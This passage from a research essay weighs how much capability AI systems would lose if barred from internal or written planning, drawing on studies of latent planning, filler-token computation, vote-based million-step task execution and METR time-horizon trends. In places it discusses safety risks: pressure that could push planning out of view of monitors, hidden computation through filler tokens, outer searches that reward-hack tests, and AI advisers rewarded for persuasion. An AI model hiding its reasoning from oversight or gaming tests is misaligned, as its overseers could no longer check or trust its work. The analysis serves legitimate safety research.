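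The loss can also be large on short tasks. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, 2026) stopped Qwen3-14B at different points in its reasoning and made it choose an answer. On 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, the model got 50.4% right with no reasoning, 60.0% after at most 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. Replacing its reasoning with an equally long passage about another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 percentage points, averaged over the stopping points, so the benefit came from the content of the reasoning and not just its length.

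A loss of 26 points on exam questions is hard to reconcile with the idea that restricted systems lose little on short tasks. But some of these questions require calculation and others require comparing possible answers, and the scores don't separate the two. The experiment also varied the amount of reasoning on the same questions, so it can't show whether the loss grows with task length. A test of that claim would vary both the amount of reasoning and the length of the task, ideally with some tasks where the model is given the plan and others where it has to find one.

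### A time horizon without written reasoning

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used METR's method to estimate the time horizons of models solving maths problems without writing any reasoning. He found a 50% time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, meaning that it could solve about half of the problems that take a person that long. He estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling about every nine months, but cautioned that a language model had estimated the human times.

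METR's estimate for the same model on software tasks was four hours and 49 minutes, about 80 times as long. That is a gap of more than six doublings, or nearly four years of progress at METR's original pace. The gap does not measure how much capability AI loses when it cannot reason in writing, because the two estimates differ in much more than that.

A maths problem may consist almost entirely of reasoning, while four hours of programming include reading files, typing, running tests and fixing small mistakes. The maths test allows a single answer, but METR's agents use tools and see the results as they work. An agent that wrote code without any other reasoning would still run a forward pass for every token it wrote, and it could use error messages to correct some of its mistakes, so its time horizon on software could be far longer than 3.5 minutes. METR also timed professionals on most of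 its tasks. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same problems with and without written reasoning.

Growth rates are somewhat easier to compare, because if the estimated human times are all off by the same factor, every horizon shifts but the doubling time does not change. The nine-month doubling time is longer than the seven months METR originally found for agents, which would mean that the gap is widening. But the difference is small enough that another kind of error could explain it. If the estimates rise too slowly as problems get harder, so that a tenfold increase in the true time appears as only 6.3-fold, the true doubling time would be 7.2 months, and the two trends would be almost the same.

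A model that must answer at once can also use extra tokens in its prompt to compute. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt put meaningless text, such as a string of counting numbers, between a maths problem and the answer. This raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. The filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel but no more layers, so it can't extend the longest chain of operations by much. It could, however, help the network examine several possibilities at once. A model banned from written reasoning can therefore still do some hidden computation, and the amount depends on details as small as the filler in a prompt.

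### How far ahead do language models plan internally?

If a network already plans well without writing out its reasoning, suppressing its chain of thought shows little about how much worse it would perform without internal search. Two studies from 2025 and 2026 looked directly for this internal planning in models much smaller than today's best.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce that word later and to choose words in between that lead up to it. The second condition excludes cases where a later word is merely predictable. For example, a reader can predict every number in the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 even if the model writing it hasn't planned anything.

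Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" rather than "a", the model has to select the noun before it writes the article. Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Hanna and Ameisen also found features, which are patterns of activity that represent particular concepts, for the planned noun. Switching these features off made the models worse at producing "an". Amplifying them fivefold corrected many of the failures, even in the models with four and eight billion parameters.

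Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. Lindsey and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents a rhyming word in advance and builds the line towards it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger Qwen3 models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the rest of the second line didn't fit the new rhyme any better than the original line had. The models kept track of the rhyme sound and chose a word to match it near the end of the line. The largest model occasionally prepared a short phrase, such as "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning improves with size but rarely reaches several tokens ahead, even at 14 billion parameters.

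In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured how much a model's internal state before its first output reveals about its state at later tokens. They found that how far ahead the models planned depended on what the task required. When the models completed sentences in an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. In a second task, a model read a jumbled list of connections between points and had to write a path from a start to a goal. Its early state contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if it had worked backwards from the goal.

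They also looked for signs that the model represented alternative paths. Every puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that didn't lead to the goal. When each path had four points, the early state of a model with ordinary training held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. With six points, the ratio was only 1.45, and accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

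Neither study establishes internal search. The first finds a single planned noun, with no visible alternative. The second finds traces of an alternative path, but a measure of shared information can't show that the network compares the paths or uses the traces at all. This result wouldn't meet Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, which require causal evidence.

On this evidence, banning internal search but allowing written reasoning would do little harm to small language models' performance on long tasks, because their internal plans seldom extend beyond a phrase. Frontier models are much larger, and if the trend with size continues, the ban would harm their performance more. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next word even after the model has guessed wrongly. In reinforcement learning, a model must continue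 from its own output, including its mistakes, so this kind of training might encourage more internal planning.

### Planning too often

Comparing agents that deliberate at every step with agents that never do assumes that more planning is better. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) tested this assumption by having an agent write a plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never. The agent, Llama-3.3-70B without further training, searched a partly hidden network of locations and played Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and has to survive.

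In both environments, agents that planned at intermediate intervals did best. Those that planned before every action backtracked the most in the search task, apparently because each new plan could send them in a different direction. Paglieri and colleagues saw the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure.

They explain it as a balance between two costs. A plan becomes less useful as circumstances change, but replacing it uses computation and can interrupt a sensible course of action. Suppose each new plan wastes two actions on average, and each action since the last plan adds 0.04 to the expected loss. An agent that plans every *k* actions then loses, per action,

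$$\frac{2}{k} + 0.02\,(k-1)$$

This is 2 if it plans before every action, 0.38 if it plans every ten actions and 1.02 if it plans every 50. The best interval depends on how quickly plans go out of date, not on the length of the task. A task ten times as long would need about ten times as many plans, each covering the same number of actions. A ban on planning in such a task would do the same damage per action at any length, and this would add up as small errors do.

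Too much reasoning can also hurt on a single question if time is short. Carlon and colleagues ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models at different effort settings and stopped the high-effort runs when a low- or medium-effort run had finished. The lower settings were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate at that point, mostly because the high-effort runs hadn't yet reached an answer. Given time to finish, the high-effort runs could be more accurate. An experiment with a tight token limit could therefore make deliberation look less valuable than it is.

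Banning planning can still hurt performance. Paglieri and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to play Crafter. Both first learned from the same recorded actions, but only one version's training data included the plans that went with them. Both then trained further with reinforcement learning, during which one could decide when to plan and the other could only act. The planning version learned faster and reached complex achievements more consistently. Because the other version was trained without planning, this comparison avoids the problem of removing planning from a system that depends on it. But it doesn't separate the benefit of comparing options from the benefit of having more tokens in which to compute.

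The order of training also mattered. Without the recorded examples, the version that could plan did worse than the one that couldn't, so a model that plans poorly may perform better without planning. With the examples, the small model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model while producing 85% fewer tokens.

Penalizing the trained agent more heavily for each token of planning made it write fewer and shorter plans, with little loss in performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that it had begun to absorb the planning into its weights. They didn't examine the network to check, and the agent might instead have learned heuristics good enough to replace the plans. These explanations have opposite implications for safety. If the agent moved its planning inside the network, pressure against written plans would preserve performance while hiding the process that developers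 wanted to prevent or monitor, whereas if it learned heuristics, the same pressure would have produced a competent agent that plans less.

Written plans also let people direct the agent. None of the agents finished Crafter alone, but the trained agent completed the game by collecting diamonds when it followed plans written by a person.

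## Can the planning be done outside the network?

The agent that completed Crafter by following a person's plans suggests a way to avoid the penalty. If people or ordinary software do the planning, divide the work and keep it on track, each call to the model can be short, however long the whole task is. A model that loses little by not planning on five-minute tasks might then lose little on five-week ones.

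### Services, search code and human planners

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building general AI out of many narrow services instead of one general agent. Sotala (2020) defines a service as something that produces a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. Translation counts as a service, even though it may require very wide knowledge. Hubinger and colleagues mention the same idea as a way to make mesa-optimizers less likely, since a network trained on a narrow task has to handle fewer kinds of situations, which makes search less useful.

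In their toy model, though, heuristics needed about 200 times as much training as search to cover 10,000 situations, and dividing that training among 200 narrow networks doesn't reduce the total. Something must also decide which service to call and when, and on a long project that decision may be most of the planning. Developers now often build narrow services by giving narrow instructions to a general-purpose model. This limits the model's job but not its training, so any search that broad training produced is still in the model.

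Drexler keeps search in the system as a whole. In his main example, engineering design, one component talks to the client, another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification, and a loop at the core proposes designs, simulates them and scores them. This is clearly planning, but it is divided among components with limited jobs, and people can see it happening.

Programmers can also write the search themselves and call a network only to evaluate the options, as in chess. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the advantage of learning a search internally. Agents that build machine-learning models use a looser version of this approach. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes how leading agents of this kind search a tree of candidate programs, in which each branch is an attempted improvement. In one agent, ordinary code chooses which program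 to improve next by weighing each program's results so far against how often the search has already tried it. But the network writes the programs, so much more can happen inside each call than when it only scores a chess position.

A human can also do the planning, as in Barak and Edelman's example of a company with a human leader and an AI adviser. Drexler argues that competition gives people little reason to hand over this role. The need for speed may force them to let AI control missile defences or financial trades, but they have time to think about strategy, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Companies already restrict their agents in a similar way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 16 of 20 deployed systems followed workflows that people had set in advance. In its survey, 68% of agents ran fewer than ten steps before a human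 had to intervene.

That arrangement takes up a lot of a person's time on long tasks. With an interruption every ten steps, a 1,000-step task has about 100 interruptions, which take more than eight hours at five minutes each. *LHAW* (2026), which studies when agents should ask for clarification, adds that work stops while the agent waits and that users lose trust in an agent that asks too often.

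### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a task into the smallest possible steps. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2<sup>*D*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution had rarely managed more than five or six disks.

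The MAKER system makes separate calls for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the resulting position. Software passes these on to the next call and discards the rest of the output, so confused reasoning can't build up in the prompt.

For each move, the software repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. Suppose a call is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, all wrong answers agree. A task with *s* steps then succeeds with probability

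$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

To succeed with probability *t*, the system needs a lead of at least

$$k = \frac{\ln\left(t^{-1/s} - 1\right)}{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

rounded up to a whole number. This lead grows only with the logarithm of *s*. Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls on average, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than the task itself.

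The formulas give these figures for a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle:

| Accuracy per call | Steps at 50% success without voting | Lead needed | Calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 693 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 69 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 1 | 42 | 210 |

Suppose a ban on planning raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%. Without voting, this cuts the horizon to a tenth. With voting, the restricted system can still do the same task but needs about four calls per step instead of three. On even longer tasks, it needs about 1.5 times as many calls as the unrestricted system. With voting, the ban would thus modestly increase the number of calls instead of reducing capability, and the relative increase would barely grow with task length.

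In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, made every move correctly with a required lead of three votes. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was about 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for those longer than 700 tokens. Discarding both kinds of answer made it less common for two calls to go wrong on the same move, though one move still took 18 votes.

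The task has to be split into small pieces, because two calls count as voting for the same answer only if their whole answers match. At 99% accuracy per move, having each call make 1,000 moves would take more than 10,000 times as much compute as having each call make one.

### What made the puzzle easy to split

The strategy in the prompt is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move with another disk. Following it requires no lookahead, and neither does leaving a multiple of four in the counter game. People had solved the planning problem long before, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the solution so that they could test execution separately from insight. MAKER is therefore a strong answer to the argument from small errors, but not to the argument from variety. MAKER also allowed deliberation, since even the shortest answers ran to about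 256 tokens, most of them written reasoning.

The puzzle is unusually convenient in other ways. The next call needs only the previous move and the current position. The strategy allows exactly one correct move at each step, so software can count identical votes. The errors were also close to independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 sampled steps, GPT-4.1 mini got no step wrong in both runs.

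In a small experiment on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues let models find the split themselves. Some model calls proposed ways to break up the problem, and others voted on the proposals. This method solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But schoolchildren learn how to split a multiplication, so the result is little evidence that models can split problems nobody knows how to divide. The researchers consider it an open question whether some important problems can't be split.

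### One hard step can stop everything

Voting needs an accuracy above 50% on every step, not just on average. If a model gets one step right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning. Requiring a lead of ten reduces that to under 2%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, ran into this problem with a puzzle in which two rows of checkers must swap places. With 13 checkers on each side, the puzzle takes only 195 moves. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy and asked for one move per call, as in MAKER. The model got most moves right nearly every time, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. When it failed, it had usually chosen the right move but written down the new position incorrectly, often by dropping one checker from a long row of identical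 ones. Voting on single moves stopped working reliably beyond 11 checkers on each side, even though the solution was thousands of times shorter than the one MAKER had found.

Their remedy was to request the next eight moves whenever the votes on a move disagree, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The software then takes a vote on what these continuations imply for the disputed move. This method solved the 13-checker puzzle in 76% of runs, compared with 28% when the researchers cut the continuations to the minimum length. It used about 7 million tokens per solution, while voting on single moves used 1.5 million. The lookahead was meant to catch copying errors, not to compare plans, but the result shows that cutting a task into the smallest possible pieces can remove information a model needs to correct itself.

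### When the next step depends on the last result

METR's long tasks can't be trivially split into shorter ones. Its typical example is debugging a complex system. If an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, an engineer might suspect the payment provider, add logging, find that the double charges occur only after a timeout, and then check the code that retries failed payments. Nobody could have written down that last step before seeing the logs.

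Software could still call a model for one step at a time, but each call would need a record of what earlier attempts had ruled out. The model would also have to choose the next experiment by comparing possible explanations and the tests that might distinguish them. A fixed workflow such as "form a hypothesis, test it, repeat" leaves this planning to the model within each call. Counting votes is also harder, because two competent engineers may reasonably choose different tests.

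Hand-written search handles some of these cases. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* describes a component that shares what went wrong in one branch of the search tree with all the others. Machine-learning work suits this approach because the software can score every program automatically. Without such a score, a network tends to make the choice instead. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes DARS-Agent, which builds a tree of possible actions but has no numerical rewards. A critic picks among the branches one decision at a time, without considering how earlier choices affected later results.

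Splitting a task among agents can also hurt performance. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. The agents used their tokens to coordinate unnecessary subtasks. By contrast, *AutoSwarm* (2026) reports that delegating work among agents raised success rates on long programming tasks by 10 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model.

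But models do the planning in that system, and also in *Planner Matters!* (2026), which raised GPT-4o's success rate from 20.4% to 44.2% by splitting a single agent into a planner and an actor. Enlarging the planner helped more than enlarging any other part. If the planner makes the most difference, a ban that weakened it would probably undo much of the gain from the split.

### Fixed workflows and free-running agents

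The broadest direct comparison is by Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built two versions of an agent for each of 19 tasks in areas such as finance, health and scheduling, using the same tools and the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In one version, people fixed the order of the steps. In the other, the model decided after each step what to do next. The versions with fixed steps averaged 64% correct at $0.70 per 100 problems, and those in which the model chose the steps averaged 56% at $1.66.

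The largest difference was on FinQA, a set of calculation questions about financial data, where the fixed workflow scored 75% and the free-running agent 32%. In simulated customer service, where the right step depends on what the customer says, the free-running agent scored slightly higher, 56% to 52%, but cost about one and a half times as much. Most of the 19 tasks are short, so the averages can't show whether fixed workflows hold up as tasks get longer.

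Kumar and colleagues also had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the workflows. For a trip-planning task on which the hand-built workflow scored 21%, Gemini wrote an ordinary Python program that scored 100% without calling any model. Programs like this extracted the facts from the question and searched for a solution, so all the planning at run time happened outside the network, although a network had devised the method. The program also bypassed the tools it was meant to use, and the researchers warn that such shortcuts can make a system harder to understand.

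*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) also reports lower costs, at a company that replaced a free-running agent with a staged process for building software that connects other programs. In an October comparison, the staged process cost 49% less and took 41% less time, but there was only weak evidence that more of its results passed the acceptance tests. Detailed instructions from people can also help. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an agent passed more checkpoints on the same 12 tasks when it had detailed instructions, at about the same cost, excluding the time needed to write the instructions.

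The accuracy advantage of planning outside the network seems to shrink as models improve. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of systems that fix software bugs, recommends fixed workflows for tight budgets or weaker models, and agents that choose their own steps for frontier models when success matters more than cost. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), an agent with almost no supporting structure solved about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software bugs. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that hand-designed tree search helped weaker models with machine-learning projects, while stronger models did as well or better without it in a plain coding session.

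One explanation in that paper is that developers increasingly train frontier models inside such sessions, rewarding them for planning and debugging over many turns. If so, outside structure has become less useful because the models have learned to plan and debug without it. A restricted model might still benefit from it, as weaker models do, but its competitors would no longer need it. None of these comparisons tested whether outside software could make up for removing a strong model's ability to plan.

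How much structure helps also depends on why a task is hard. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) found that its framework's benefit depended on whether the main difficulty was staying reliable over many steps or solving one particular step. The framework used 24% fewer tokens than the ordinary agent on one set of tasks but 3.6 times as many output tokens on another. The Towers of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle fit this pattern, since repetition solved the first but couldn't get past a few bad moves in the second.

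### Is a planning system safer if its networks don't plan?

Meyerson and colleagues think the planning can be done outside the network. A model call that handles only one small step has little information and little influence, so developers can isolate it and check its output. It would be hard for independent calls to coordinate on something harmful, and small models may be good enough for most of the work. Drexler adds that developers would select each component for efficiency at a limited job, which discourages behavior outside that job.

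The objection is that a system made of such parts can still generate options, score them against an objective and pursue the best one. If the objective is wrong, the system will competently pursue the wrong thing, whether the search happens inside or outside the network. Checking the parts individually may not reveal this, just as a clerk who approves one small payment can't tell that a thousand of them will empty the account.

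Still, moving the search into ordinary code guards against the inner alignment problem, because people can read the objective in a program and change it. This protection is weaker when a learned network supplies the scores. Chang and colleagues' robots did worse with search because it favoured actions whose value the network had overestimated, and a search over business plans could go wrong in the same way. *SpecBench* (2026) studies a related risk in programming. It wraps coding agents in an outer search that refines programs to pass more tests, and measures reward hacking, which means passing the tests without doing the job. Such a search can select a program that games the tests even if no network had that objective.

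AI systems that advise human planners can also influence them. Drexler points out that optimizing an adviser for the results its clients achieve also rewards it for persuading them to accept its advice. His remedy is to judge advice by what would happen if the client followed it, so the adviser gets no reward for persuasion. But he expects competition to work against this remedy, because customers may prefer the adviser whose suggestions appeal to them most.

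The safety benefit is greatest when people or readable code supply the plan, as in the Towers of Hanoi. A network without search would also lose little on such tasks, because someone already knew how to do them. In the double-charging example, the software can keep the records and run the tests, but a model or an engineer still has to decide what to try next. If the model decides, developers have to check its reasoning, and a ban on planning would remove the ability they rely on.

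## How fast is AI moving to long tasks, and is that where the paid work is?

The argument against forbidding planning depends on a forecast that AI will move on to long tasks and that much of the paid work will be there, because a penalty that grows with task length would hardly matter to a company that sells only short tasks. METR's time horizons are evidence for the move to long tasks, but the claim about paid work needs separate evidence about the economy.

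### The measured trend

METR announced the time horizon in March 2025 and reported that it was doubling about every seven months. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also said that agents couldn't yet reliably do fairly simple remote office work, and that it was unclear how the trend corresponded to real-world impact.

In January 2026, METR replaced the original tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 of them take a person at least eight hours, up from 14. METR estimated new horizons for 14 models and compared the trends:

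| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of row. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes on the new tasks. Another year of growth would bring the best models to about 19 hours on the first trend, 37 on the second and 90 on the third.

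Only some of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks, because the doubling time also gets shorter from row to row on the old tasks. The new set lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. The first row didn't change because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Progress in early 2026 was faster than some close observers expected. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most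 METR's tasks could reliably measure.

Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in the update they published on 20 November. According to press reports, the doubling time in the update is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, and a naive extrapolation puts the horizon at 200 hours in July 2027. The horizon would grow about fivefold in a year at the slow end of that interval and about fiftyfold at the fast end.

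### Why the newest horizons are the least certain

The estimates are weakest at the top of the range. METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Agents also complete many of the long tasks, so few failures remain to show where a strong model's limit is. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 long software tasks at least some of the time, and the 95% interval for its time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis now matter more too. In early 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it kept the fitted curves from becoming extreme, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less.

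Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the human times because METR recruited its engineers mainly through its staff's professional network and paid them by the hour. METR offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the largest one, so most of the others would have made more money by working slowly.

Such errors wouldn't change the doubling time if they were proportionally the same at every task length, but Witkin thinks they probably aren't. Specialists might save little time on very short tasks and a lot on long ones. Suppose they were no faster on a one-minute task but ten times faster on one that METR puts at 1,000 minutes, with the advantage growing steadily in between. The range of task lengths would then shrink from 1,000-fold to 100-fold. Growth would still be exponential, but a doubling time of four months would become six.

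ErnestScribbler's November robustness check found a stable doubling time, but it also describes a bias that could make growth look slower than it is. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than they would have been with the engineers who timed the easy ones. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data that METR hasn't published. Counting the engineers' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which is small compared with several years of exponential growth.

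The past trend therefore looks fairly secure, but whether it will continue seems uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four different curves fit the existing results about equally well but give very different forecasts.

### A tenfold increase is not always the same step

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced the logarithm of task length in METR's formula with a function *f* whose shape they estimated from the data:

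$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>(t)* is the chance that model *j* completes a task of length *t*, *α<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability and *β* is a slope that all models share. The function *f* converts length into difficulty. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line.

It was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a three-minute one, but a five-hour task, which is ten times longer again, is much more difficult. Suppose a model completes half of all three-minute tasks. With METR's kind of curve and the slope of 0.86 from the earlier example, it would complete only 12% of 30-minute tasks. If difficulty doesn't rise between three and 30 minutes, it would complete half of those as well, and a tiny improvement could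 move its measured horizon from three minutes to 30.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting the curves. It predicted success better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. The advantage came largely from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, which are well behind today's best models.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is that people spend much of a short task on things that aren't difficult for AI. Witkin cites METR's own review of 50 recordings, in which people doing tasks of five to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

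When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' abilities directly and rescaled them, the result almost matched METR's original chart. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why *f* should stay straight for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours the suite covered. Horizons could jump from 30 hours to 300 with little new ability if *f* became flat again, or seem to stall while models kept improving if it became steeper.

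The flat stretch also makes it harder to measure the loss from a ban in time horizons. If an unrestricted model has a horizon of 15 minutes and a restricted one has a horizon of 4 minutes, the ratio is almost four, but their abilities may be nearly the same. If both horizons were above 30 minutes, a similar ratio would mean a much larger loss of ability.

Task length leaves much of a model's success or failure unexplained, even where *f* is steep. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if only length and a model's overall ability determined its chance of success, and every run were independent, all of the model's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. They actually did 83% of the time. A model usually either can or can't do a particular task, and the task's length is only a rough guide to which.

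### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can score the answers. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions because training can reward correct answers automatically. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

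Kwa and colleagues rated their original tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. Witkin points out that no model in that study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models were from early 2025, and current ones would do much better. But METR still cautions that most jobs don't consist of well-specified tasks, and that agents' scores fall substantially when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

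A single mistake seldom ruins one of METR's tasks, and few of the tasks require the agent to ration a limited resource. As in the drone example, short planning windows work well under these conditions and can fail badly without them. METR's long tasks may therefore need less lookahead than equally long work in a business. A network without search could do well on them and still fail at a project with a fixed budget and an irreversible decision.

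METR tried to cover more open-ended work in its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The suggested explanation is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

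This partly fits Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would have its greatest advantage where people can soon judge the results. However, weak judgment and task length are separate problems. Scoring a philosophical argument may take only minutes, while porting a large program to another language may take a person months yet be easy to check. If the remaining weakness is mainly in judgment, it could appear in short tasks as well as long ones.

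### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff were giving agents increasingly complex tasks, and the agents were succeeding more often. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

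OpenAI's November *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, examined where the agents' performance was still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from reportedly 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. An average success rate for one range of task lengths therefore hides large differences between kinds of work.

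If OpenAI's tasks followed a curve as steep as the one in the earlier example, a rise from 23% to 46% would mean the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months. That is a doubling every four months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the data from OpenAI and Google very differently. Naam compares the companies' internal results with estimates of how the same models would do on METR's tasks. METR hadn't measured all these models, so the estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At an 80% success rate, the estimated METR horizons are 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's real work and 41 times the horizon for Google's.

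Naam also puts the best horizon at the start of September at 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so those figures must be about 12 and nine minutes respectively. From June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than in extrapolations of METR's trend.

The two readings of OpenAI's data can both be right. Success on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's original tasks, the 50% horizon was only four to six times the 80% horizon. Agents at OpenAI may have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. A company could accept that unreliability when trying out an idea, but not when it needs every invoice to be right.

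An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. Naam lists this among the objections to the comparison. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. For the two-hour model from the earlier example, this would cut the 80% horizon from 24 minutes to about five. If 19% were impossible, the horizon would fall about 33-fold, to less than a minute. A fairly small share of impossible tasks could therefore produce Naam's whole gap. METR's suite contains fewer such tasks because its staff check and repair them. We can't tell how much of the gap reflects weaker agents without knowing how many impossible tasks are in OpenAI's data.

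Converting from one scale to the other is also uncertain. METR warns that its 80% horizons aren't fully independent of its 50% horizons. Better results on very hard tasks can flatten the fitted curve and so lower the 80% horizon.

### Is most of the value in long tasks?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that someone paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In results that Anthropic published in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

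This is strong evidence that AI is becoming able to do paid work outside software tests. It is weaker evidence about length, because one overall score doesn't show whether the remaining failures are the longest projects, the ones with the vaguest instructions or the ones that need aesthetic judgment. Freelance projects also don't represent all paid work, because a client has to be able to describe the job to an outsider and judge the result, and much of what employees do can't be handed over that way.

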